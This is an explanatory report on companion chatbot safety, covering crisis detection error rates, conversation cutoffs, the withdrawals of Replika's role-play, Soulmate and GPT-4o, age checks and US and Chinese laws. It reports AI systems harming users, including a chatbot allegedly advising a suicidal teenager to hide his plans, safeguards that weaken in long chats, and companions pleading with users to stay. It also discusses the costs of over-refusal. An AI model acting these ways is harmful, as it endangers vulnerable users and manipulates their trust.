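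Adam's Law is triggered by an imminent threat, which must be rarer still. If 100 people in a million met that condition, the same detector would flag 95 of them and 9,999 others, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more children in danger.

Real detectors may be worse than this imaginary one. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tested SHIELD, a system that looks for unhealthy emotional behaviour in a chatbot's replies, such as manipulation or encouragement to withdraw from other people. It caught 59% of the problem replies and correctly passed 95% of the others. In that test, 13% of the replies were bad, and about 63% of SHIELD's flags were right. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.15%, only about one flag in 58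 would be right.

SHIELD serves a different purpose from a suicide detector, and the researchers tested it on artificial, single-exchange conversations. Still, a false alarm is less disruptive when a system checks the chatbot's replies rather than the user. If it blocks a harmless reply by mistake, the chatbot can write another one, and nobody has to phone a parent. A system of this kind could also have blocked the advice Adam allegedly received to hide his plans, without judging how likely he was to act on them.

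How much the false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with them.

| Response | For someone planning suicide | For someone flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No information about methods, but perhaps no support either | A novelist or student gets no answer |
| Crisis referral | A number to call | A few seconds' distraction |
| Transfer to a safer model | More careful replies | Replies that may be slower or too cautious |
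| Connection to a person | Someone who can arrange help | An offer they can decline |
| Notice to a parent | An adult nearby who may be able to step in | A frightened parent and a loss of privacy |
| Conversation cutoff | An end to harmful replies, and perhaps to their only support | A lost conversation, and a reason to avoid the subject |

A helpline message is worth showing even if seven out of eight people who see it don't need it. Some of the people flagged by mistake will be grieving or depressed, and may be glad to have the helpline's number. It is much harder to justify mistakenly ending 9,985 conversations, or sending 9,985 alarming messages to families, to reach 1,425 people.

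Human review can remove many of the false alarms, but only if there are few enough flags to check. With 900 million users, the imaginary detector would produce more than ten million flags a week. If each took five minutes to check, the operator would need over 21,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team, which can work only if they see a small fraction of conversations. Parental notices and trusted contacts limit the workload because they cover only people who have linked an account or nominated someone.

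### Should a chatbot be able to hang up?

Ending a conversation prevents the chatbot from describing a suicide method or telling a teenager to keep a secret from his parents. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have prevented Adam's death by keeping its original refusals, or by "automatically ending and escalating dangerous chats". Escalating presumably means bringing in a person, which would be much safer than only ending the chat.

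OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, which gives the Raines another argument. Closing the conversation and starting a new one should restore the safeguards. The new chat would lack the earlier warning signs, but a safety summary could carry them over. The operator could therefore end the old conversation without abandoning the user, by opening a new one with a safer model and giving it the summary.

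The clinical objection to a cutoff is that someone in crisis may experience an abrupt ending as rejection, especially just after disclosing something they may never have told anyone. They could conclude that talking about suicide drives others away, and be less willing to tell a doctor or friend. They might also learn to word their messages to avoid detection. Zhu and colleagues associate abrupt refusals with distress, which gives this objection some support.

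Crisis counsellors generally try to keep a person talking while they arrange help. OpenAI's instruction not to "quit the conversation" resembles that practice, so the company may have had a better motive than the Raines suggest. But staying with someone in crisis helps only if the replies remain safe. A good counsellor doesn't become more likely to give dangerous advice during a long call, whereas OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's replies sometimes didn't remain safe.

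A cutoff is also easy to evade unless it covers the whole account. If ChatGPT had ended the chat at each of the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems classified as self-harm content, Adam could have opened a new chat. Locking his account for a day would have been harder to get around, but he could have gone to another company's chatbot, possibly one with weaker safeguards.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that some models of its chatbot, Claude, could end conversations with persistently abusive users as a last resort, after attempts to redirect them had failed. The company added this ability out of concern for the possible welfare of the model, not for the safety of users. It told Claude not to use the ability when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. That exception covers the people whom the Raines want a cutoff to protect.

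Anthropic's exception seems right as a default. An operator should first block the harmful reply, move the conversation to a safer model and offer a direct line to a person. If the replies are still unsafe, the operator should stop the chatbot, because a chatbot that gives dangerous replies is worse for the user than no chatbot. It should still tell the user on screen what is happening, keep the helpline one tap away and make clear that the user hasn't done anything wrong.

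### What the evidence can't yet settle

No published trial seems to have compared these responses by what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI's tests measure whether ChatGPT's replies match the company's idea of a good reply. They can't show whether the user then called a helpline, told a friend or survived.

Experts often disagree about what a good reply is. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. In conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But clinicians rating the same response agreed on whether it was desirable only 71–77% of the time. According to Fortune (2025), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide and found that all three needed "further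 refinement". Those models are now out of date, and the study did not measure how the answers affected people.

There is particularly little evidence about how well referrals work. OpenAI says Adam was referred to help more than 100 times, which shows that repeating a referral isn't always enough, but people who called a helpline and recovered don't appear in lawsuits. From July 2027, California will require reports on the number of crisis referrals, but not on how many users followed them.

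Operators could find out more without putting anyone at greater risk. They could show half of the users flagged for suicidal thoughts a helpline number and the other half a button that places the call, then compare how many got through to a counsellor. Randomly cutting people off in a crisis would be unethical, but an operator that has already decided to end a conversation could compare ways of doing so, such as a message on a locked screen and a handover to a counsellor. It could then ask the users a few days later how they were doing and whether they had talked to anyone.

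## Withdrawing a companion: Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

A user whose conversation is cut off can usually start another, unless the operator has withdrawn the companion. Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in February 2023, and the companion app Soulmate closed later that year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days, and retired it in February 2026. Replika, the only one of the three that was responding to a regulator, withdrew only a feature, but many of its users felt that they had lost the companion itself.

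### Italy's order against Replika

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order provisionally barring Luka, the American company that runs Replika, from processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. The Garante relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Replika can't answer a message without processing it, so the order effectively suspended the service in Italy.

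Press reports had suggested that the app put minors and emotionally vulnerable people at risk, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. Luka said that minors were not allowed on Replika, but it had no way of keeping them out. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, 2024).

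The final decision came more than two years later, in April 2025. Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025) reports a fine of €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing before the order, and the age checks it added afterwards still had several faults. The Garante also opened an investigation into how Luka trained its model. A court challenge to the decision followed.

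Data protection law let the Garante act within days, when no country had rules written for companion chatbots. But the fine was for privacy failures and did not address how Luka had treated users already attached to their companions.

### What happened when the role-play stopped

The order applied only to Italy, but Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had exchanged sexual messages with their users now replied "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and role-play was part of a subscription that cost up to $19.99 a month. Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

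On 24 March, seven weeks later, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version of their companion, including the role-play. The offer did not depend on age, so a 15-year-old who had joined in January would have qualified unless the new age checks caught them.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. Part of that rise came from people posting more, but the negative share of posts also grew by about 11 percentage points. That share had fallen slightly over the same weeks of 2022, so the time of year doesn't explain the increase.

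Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, while mentions of a refund rose from 3 to 321. Anger at the company was much more common than explicit signs of a mental health problem, though 63 such posts in under four weeks is still worrying. The software that sorted the posts also made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

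The researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever, to find out whether they would grieve or merely be annoyed. On a scale of 0 to 100, the users rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app, so by "mourn" they seem to have meant more than ordinary frustration with a product. The sample probably leaned towards devoted users, because Replika's chief executive helped to recruit it from the company's official forums.

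A further experiment tested Luka's remedy of letting users switch back to the old version. The researchers asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update, which for some made the companion cold and uninterested. In that group, people who could switch back expected to mourn less than those who couldn't, with scores of 39 and 51. But 39 was still far above the score of 16 among people who could switch back but whose companion hadn't changed. The companion's rejection apparently hurt even when people could undo it. These are predictions about an imaginary event, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

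### Soulmate: a week's notice

Soulmate announced its closure about a week in advance. Do and colleagues found that the company offered users no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. They attribute the closure to organisational changes, so it was not a measure to protect users.

Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described a complicated loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death. One user, Mike, who had created a companion called Anne, told Banks, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* He hoped she could come back. Other users held digital funerals.

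How people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, explains that users who considered the personality portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate mourned a permanent death. A copy of their old chats might have been useful to the first group, but it would have done much less for someone who believed that Anne had died with the app.

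Banks's study gives a good picture of how losing a companion can feel, but it can't show how common severe grief was. People who didn't feel much had little reason to answer questions about their loss. Answers from the days around a shutdown also can't show who had recovered three months later, or who was eventually glad to have stopped.

### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. After an outcry under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February. The Guardian reported that people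 with GPT-4o partners thought it cruel to choose the day before Valentine's Day.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for practical work. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting a chance to say goodbye.

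Many users objected both to losing the model and to how OpenAI had made the change. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away the option turned private complaints into a collective protest. That fits the data, but people who already thought in terms of rights may have been more likely to mention choice.

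Wu followed the protest for much longer, collecting 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. The Guardian noted that users could reproduce a companion's memories and quirks on other models, but the users it described said nothing compared to GPT-4o.

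These numbers are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, or about seven for every million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Everyone in both samples had used a hashtag calling for the model to be kept.

Comparing the two removals can't show whether advance notice helped. Users had no notice in August and two weeks in February. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, but by then the movement had had six months to grow, and users had good reason to think this removal was final.

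Replika's change seems to have caused more distress than the August removal of GPT-4o, even though Replika's users kept their companions and OpenAI's users lost the model. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison of Reddit posts after the two events that found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health among Replika users, probably because more of them used the chatbot for a relationship. In surveys, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, while ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship.

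### Was GPT-4o unsafe enough to withdraw?

Withdrawing a dangerous product can be right even if it causes its users pain. Adam Raine's parents blame the way GPT-4o answered their son on the instructions OpenAI gave it. OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. But Do and colleagues class GPT-4o's removal in August as ordinary product development, and OpenAI's decision to bring the model back suggests that the company didn't consider the removal urgent.

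*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o against two later OpenAI models in 14 scripted conversations, including one with a suicidal user and one with a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. For detecting a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.4 and the newer GPT-5-mini averaged 9.2. The gap was much wider in the early turns of a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

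The newer model was also more willing to give advice that Keeman and Keeman thought better left to professionals. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.6 for safe advice, compared with 9.7 for GPT-4o. Empathy scores were almost identical across the models, which seems to contradict users who said the new models had lost their warmth. But nearly all the scores were close to 9, so the scale may have been too coarse to register a difference that users noticed. The scores also don't measure whether a model still seems like Rui, because the judge rated replies to a scripted stranger.

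If GPT-4o was worse at recognising a suicidal teenager, that is a strong reason to stop teenagers from using it and a fairly good reason to retire it, but it doesn't settle how quickly OpenAI should have retired it. In September 2025, OpenAI began a compromise: it switched sensitive conversations to safer models, even for users who had chosen GPT-4o. Some users complained about this too, but it let them keep the companion for ordinary conversation.

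### Thirty disruptions compared

A September 2026 comparison by Do and colleagues covers 30 changes to companion services on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Operators made 15 of them for safety or regulatory reasons, 11 for commercial or organisational reasons and 5 as part of product development, with one change counted in two categories. In eleven of the 30 changes, users lost a whole service, a character or a model. The rest included new filters, caps on messages, and the removal of Replika's role-play.

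The researchers could measure the response to 19 of these events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it. Software checked each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of any language associated with grief, which gave a daily figure for each outcome.

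Their method, an interrupted time series, uses the earlier days to estimate what would have happened without the change. In simplified form, the model for each event is:

*expected level = baseline + existing trend + movement in comparison forums + jump + change in trend*

The last two terms apply only from the day of the change. The jump measures the immediate response, and the change in trend shows whether it then fades or grows. The comparison forums are about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If an election raised anxiety everywhere in the same week, for example, the model should attribute some of the rise to the election rather than the chatbot. The researchers also analysed the events jointly, so that the general pattern could make estimates from small forums less erratic.

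| Outcome | Estimated immediate rise | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (odds) | 10.1% | 0.3% to 21% |
| Stress (odds) | 5.8% | 0.2% to 12% |
| Suicidal expression (odds) | 11.5% | −1% to 25% |
| Emotional intensity of grief language | 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

The rises are modest for a whole forum. If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 1.11%, or 11 more posts in every 10,000. But a small average could hide severe distress in a few people. The ranges for suicidal expression and grief include a small fall. The researchers kept both results because they used a different standard, which is to expect at most 5% of their reported effects to be in the wrong direction. A rise in suicidal expression is therefore likely but not certain.

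The effect depended more on what the change took away. When an event removed or restricted something users relied on to keep up the relationship, as when Replika ended role-play, the odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 46% more than at other events, and the odds of loneliness by 35% more. The size of the estimate for suicidal expression is very uncertain, with a range of about 10% to 91%, but the range doesn't include zero.

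Practical help also seemed to matter. The odds of loneliness rose by an estimated 49% more when operators offered no help than when they offered something like a chat export or temporary access to the old model. This is encouraging because an operator can provide an export even when it has to close. But the estimate depends on a few events, and a company that helps its users leave may also have treated them better in other ways.

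Stress declined after the initial jump, at a rate that would cancel the average rise in about two weeks. The study stops at 14 days, so it can't show whether that happened.

### What posts on a forum can't show

The study measures what people wrote, so some of its results could come from changes in who was posting. If contented users stop posting after a shutdown and upset users post more often, the share of distressed posts will rise even if nobody feels worse than before. People who rarely visited the forum may also start posting complaints. Following the same individuals before and after a change would solve part of this problem.

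Classifying the posts is also difficult. The researchers trained their classifiers to recognise suicidal expression using posts from a forum for people considering suicide. The classifiers might wrongly flag a user who writes that the company "killed" a companion, or that part of them died with it, because the vocabulary is similar. They were about 90% accurate in tests, so they have the same problem with false alarms as a crisis detector. Nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts harmed themselves.

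The choice of events probably makes disruptions look worse than they usually are. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction. Operators constantly adjust their models, and most changes draw no protest.

Most importantly, forum posts leave out the people a withdrawal protected. Suppose Replika's role-play had exposed thousands of children to sexual messages, and ending it protected them. Adults who lost a partner would post about it, but a 12-year-old who never received the messages would have nothing to post about. The study can show that withdrawals probably hurt people, but not whether they did more harm than good.

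### Does a warning soften the loss?

Do and colleagues coded whether users had adequate information before each change. The immediate rise in distress was no larger when users lacked this information, although signs of depression may have grown faster over the following days. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because users lacked adequate information before 20 of the 30 changes, leaving few for comparison.

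Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, directly tested the effect of warning users before a companion stops. Their 26 participants talked to an AI companion in an immersive setting with smart glasses. For some, the companion stopped suddenly, while others received a warning first. Those who were warned reported significantly less sense of loss, and the difference was largest for sadness. The warning explained about a quarter of the variation in loss that other factors in the analysis did not.

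The benefit was greater for participants who felt a stronger bond with the companion. The difference between the two warning conditions, in standard deviations (*d*), was −1.55 for strongly attached participants and −0.81 for the others, where a negative figure means less loss. Both effects are large by the usual conventions. But dividing 26 people by attachment and by warning leaves only six or seven in each group, so the gap between −1.55 and −0.81 could easily be due to chance.

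The experiment also differed greatly from a real withdrawal, because participants met their companion during the study and did not have the months with it that Mike had with Anne. Notice might help more when people have a long relationship to end, but it could also cause two weeks of dread, which this experiment could not measure. The finding suggests that a warning is worthwhile when it is easy and safe to give, but it does not show whether a week's notice is better than a month's.

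### Designing an ending

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) contrasts the retirement of a model, which is abrupt, affects all users at once and allows no reunion, with the loss of a loved one, for which illness or distance often prepares people. This overstates the difference, since Soulmate's users had a week to prepare and GPT-4o came back. But the contrast shows how much of the harshness comes from the operator's decisions, because a company can choose to give people time and a way to take something with them.

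Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who ended a relationship themselves showed more closure than those whose companion changed or disappeared. They propose that operators give a clear ending, help users turn to new activities, mark role-play as fiction, and encourage relationships with other people. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) indirectly supports that idea by listing both the lack of natural endpoints and vulnerability to the product being shut down as potentially harmful traits. A companion designed to last three months would partly avoid both problems, but few companies would want to lose subscribers when that period ended.

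More conventional proposals include advance notice, a gradual wind-down and readable copies of old chats. Lai suggests archives and optional access to the old model. Some companies have already taken similar steps. When Inflection shifted its focus to business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. After its funding collapsed, the company behind Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions.

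| Measure | Must the chatbot keep running? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Yes | Users remain exposed to whatever is wrong with it |
| Access to the old version | Yes | The same, for longer |
| A farewell | Only if the companion delivers it | The companion may plead with the user to stay |
| Export of old chats | No | The user may rebuild a harmful character elsewhere |
| Support from a person | No | Too few staff when everyone needs help at once |

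These designs can conflict. An archive may comfort someone who wants to remember a companion, but it may also sustain the hope of bringing it back. A company that removes a character for encouraging self-harm shouldn't give users the instructions for recreating it. A readable copy of the conversations is less risky than a file that another app can load, though a determined user could recreate the character from either.

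A farewell message needs similar care. Some apps already press users to stay when they say an ordinary goodbye, so a companion might plead not to be shut down. The operator could write the message instead, explaining what is ending, whether the decision is final and where to find help. This would also be more honest than having the chatbot act out a death.

### When notice prolongs the danger

Advance notice is kind to users when a company is closing because it has run out of money. But if the chatbot is telling teenagers how to kill themselves, two weeks' notice means it can keep doing so for two more weeks. Users who are attached to the chatbot might also talk to it more before it shuts down.

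The right length of notice depends on how fast the chatbot is causing harm and how much distress the warning would prevent. An abrupt closure might, for example, lead to ten serious crises among users, and a week's notice might reduce this to five. If the chatbot causes two such crises a day, the extra week causes 14 to prevent five. If it causes one a month, the extra week causes about a quarter of one, and the notice is clearly worthwhile. Nobody has real figures for either kind of harm, so an operator or regulator has to estimate them, and should be wary of a company that finds the danger small whenever closing would be expensive.

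The Garante had a good case for acting immediately to protect children, since Replika had no working way to identify them. Luka had less reason to leave adults without an explanation. It could have switched off role-play for everyone at once, told users why on the same day, and promised to restore it to adults who passed a proper age check. This would have protected children just as well. Adults would still have been upset, but they would have known that their companion had turned cold because of a temporary rule and wasn't rejecting them.

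Most of the other measures don't require the chatbot to keep talking. An operator can stop all new replies and still let users read their old conversations. It can put a helpline on the closed app's home screen and pay trained people to answer messages for the next few weeks. When the danger affects only one group, the operator can remove that group first and give the rest more time, as Character.AI did when it barred minors from open-ended chat.

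Regulators could order a company to stop the dangerous function immediately and to provide a plan for the people who depended on it. China's rules already require notice when a service closes, even in an emergency, but users need more than that. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year will also want to know what happens to those conversations and whom they can talk to once the service is gone.

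## Coverage, age checks and enforcement compared

An operator has to know which of its users are children before it can take a dangerous chatbot away from them. Most safeguards that a user can't dismiss also require this knowledge. The main measures compared here include S9051B, a New York law that bans a list of companion-like features for minors from 1 January 2027, and the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would bar minors from AI companions nationwide.

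| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers it | Can the user dismiss it? | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's reminder law | All users of AI companions | The start of an interaction, then every three hours | Yes | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 reminders | Adults whom the chatbot could mislead; known minors until the end of 2026 | For adults, the risk of confusion; for minors, every three hours | Yes | Users who suffer an injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
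| Adam's Law time limits (from July 2027) | Under-18s, and everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages | One hour in a session or two hours in a day | No; only a parent can change the limits | Public prosecutors; children who suffer harm | Up to $15,000 per affected child; actual damages |
| China's two-hour notice | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | Yes | Internet regulator and other authorities | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service |
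| China's ban on virtual partners and relatives | Under-18s | The type of character | No, even with a parent's consent | Internet regulator and other authorities | The same |
| Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat | Users it identifies as under 18 | Any attempt to chat | No, but a misclassified adult can prove their age | The company itself | None |
| New York's S9051B | Known minors, and users whose age the operator hasn't checked | The chatbot's behaviour, at any time | No, but an adult can pass an age check | State attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
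| GUARD Act (proposed) | Under-18s | Any use of an AI companion | No | US attorney general; states can seek court orders | Up to $250,000 per violation |

Adults mostly get notices they can ignore, while the limits that stop someone from chatting are for children. An adult usually meets one of these limits only when the operator mistakes them for a child or hasn't checked their age.

Coverage also depends on which products count as companions. Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared apply only to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska extend to any bot that simulates human conversation. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. Exempting general assistants would leave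 a large gap, since Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT and not in an app sold as a companion.

### How an operator learns a user's age

The simplest method is to ask users their age, which preserves adults' privacy but lets a child type any birth year. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in 2024 that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 claimed to be 18 or older on social media. Even so, Tobey and colleagues found that most of the state laws protect minors only if the operator knows a user is under 18 or has good reason to think so. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age, though Georgia requires this only where the risk of access to sexually explicit features justifies it.

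An ID check compares a photograph of a passport or driving licence with a selfie. It is the most reliable method for an honest adult who has the documents, but it can't establish who uses the account later, and some adults have no suitable ID. Operators can also rely on a credit card or bank account, because the bank has already checked the customer's identity. A teenager who borrows a parent's card may still pass the check.

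Facial age estimation needs no documents. Software estimates a person's age from a selfie, using patterns learned from faces of known age. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate software was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs. Newer software is probably more accurate, but visa photographs are clearer than most selfies.

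An error of three years can easily put someone close to 18 on the wrong side of the age limit. The table below shows roughly how many people would pass as adults if errors followed a bell curve and averaged three years at every age. The operator can require an estimate of at least 18, or set a higher pass mark of 25 as a safety margin.

| Actual age | Pass with a mark of 18 | Pass with a mark of 25 |
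|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | Almost all | 90% |

The higher threshold keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but nine out of ten 20-year-olds have to prove their age some other way, usually with ID. The method therefore mainly spares older adults from showing documents.

Operators can also infer age from what people write and do, as Character.AI and China's Maoxiang have tried. Users don't have to do anything, but the operator has to analyse their private conversations and needs a reliable record of their real ages to measure how often its estimates are wrong.

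### What adults give up

An ID check can connect a legal name to an account full of intimate conversations. Someone who tells a companion chatbot about an affair or a suicide attempt may have chosen it because they could stay anonymous. The ID documents are also a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers may have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals.

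Operators can avoid some of this risk by having an outside company check the ID and send them only the answer "over 18". The operator then never learns the user's name, and the checker never sees the chats. New York's S9051B encourages this arrangement. It requires operators to offer more than one age-check method, including at least one that either doesn't need government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. Users still have to trust that the checker and the operator don't compare records.

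The GUARD Act has weaker privacy rules. It would limit what data companies collect and how long they keep it, but would not require an anonymous option. Everyone would need an account to use a companion, and operators would have to recheck ages periodically. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child and could face an age check tied to sensitive personal or financial data.

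### California's choice: find out, or treat everyone as a child

Adam's Law gives operators two ways to comply. The first relies on California's Digital Age Assurance Act, under which an app requests the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. Whoever sets up the device enters the age, and nobody has to verify it. If no signal is available, the operator uses the standard for determining age in California's law on addictive social media feeds.

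This reveals little about the user, because the app receives an age range and not a name. It works well if a parent enters the child's real age when setting up the phone. But a 14-year-old who inherits her brother's old phone, still registered to an adult, could get a companion with no time limits.

The second way is to give every user the protections for children, though the operator can relax the default settings for known adults. On a literal reading of the text on GovBuddy, that exception covers only those settings, so the operator would still have to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from simulating romance or encouraging emotional reliance, even when the user is a known adult who wants this.

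A company that makes a homework helper might happily accept those terms, but the maker of a companion app like Replika almost certainly wouldn't, because many of its users want a romantic partner. The choice pushes the makers of the most intimate products towards determining users' ages, and those are the products where a mistake about a child's age would matter most.

An operator that follows California's first route may still need another age check in New York. S9051B lets operators accept a user's stated age only when the user claims to be a minor, so an age that somebody typed into a phone might not be enough to show that the user is an adult.

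### False ages, other apps and private models

How often children lie about their age depends on how easy it is and how much they want to get in. Ofcom's 22% comes from social media sites that mostly accepted whatever age users gave. Among the heavy young gamers in China whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 14% had used a relative's identity to get past an official ID check. These figures measure different things in different countries, so they can't establish that ID checks cut evasion by a third. But they suggest that a sizeable minority of determined children will still get past a stricter check.

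Teenagers barred from one app can switch to another without lying about their age, and an app run from abroad may not comply with California's limits. The studies of Character.AI's ban didn't measure how many teenagers switched.

A user can also download an openly available language model and run it on a laptop. No company needs to be involved in the conversation, so nobody can enforce a session limit, send a helpline number or withdraw the companion. That permanence is attractive to an adult who dreads losing a companion the way GPT-4o's users did. How common this is is hard to measure, because a privately run model sends no usage data to anyone.

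Technical tools probably aren't the main way that children avoid restrictions yet. In the interviews for *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, children ignored such tools because a new account and a false age worked just as well. If the big companies prevent this, more teenagers may look for private models or obscure apps, which would have fewer safeguards than the services that blocked them.

An age check can be useful even if some children get round it. It may keep out a curious 11-year-old who would have tried a companion chatbot because it was available. But the children most attached to a chatbot have the strongest reason to get round the check, so a fall in the number of young users could look like success even if those at greatest risk are still using chatbots.

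### What regulators will be able to see

Under SB 243, operators will send California's Office of Suicide Prevention annual reports on crisis referrals, without personal information. Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that operators must use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't specify which methods qualify.

Referral counts are easy to misread. If one app reports 10,000 referrals and another of the same size reports 500, the first may have more users in distress or a better detector. An operator whose detector misses users in distress could report reassuringly low figures. The state would need to test both detectors the same way before it could compare the two companies.

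An early draft of SB 243 required independent audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement. Adam's Law restores it for products that admit children. An auditor must examine whether the operator has followed its own policies and the law, and describe any testing of whether its safeguards work. The operator pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result.

For chatbots already on the market, the first audits are due in 2029 at the earliest, with further audits every two years. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt. Character.AI's revenue ran at about $64 million a year at its peak, so a company several times its size would be exempt. OpenAI will have to get ChatGPT audited, but apps built entirely around simulated partners may go without an audit for years. The exemption spares small companies an expensive process, but a companion app can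 do serious harm even if it makes little money.

The public will see only a high-level summary on the operator's website. The attorney general gets a fuller summary and can demand the report itself "for cause", but must keep it confidential. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies franker with their auditors, but outside researchers won't see any test results unless the company chooses to include them in the public summary.

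By 2028 the attorney general must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots. Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must also let outsiders report safety incidents to them directly. These reports could reveal a problem years before an audit does. For example, a parent who finds that her son has been chatting for five hours a day can tell that the time limit has failed without seeing the company's records.

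### Penalties, private suits and the first state cases

Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently let the daily limit fail for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. An operator would have to break New York's reminder law every day for about nine years to owe that much. Among public prosecutors, only the attorney general can ask for a court order to stop the violation, so local prosecutors are limited mainly to seeking money.

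Families can also sue for damages or a court order, but they must show that the violation caused actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law sets no minimum award. A girl who developed an eating disorder after a chatbot encouraged her to starve herself could use the messages as evidence. A boy who became depressed after his session limit failed would have a harder case, because he would have to prove that the extra hours caused the depression, and research so far offers little support for that claim.

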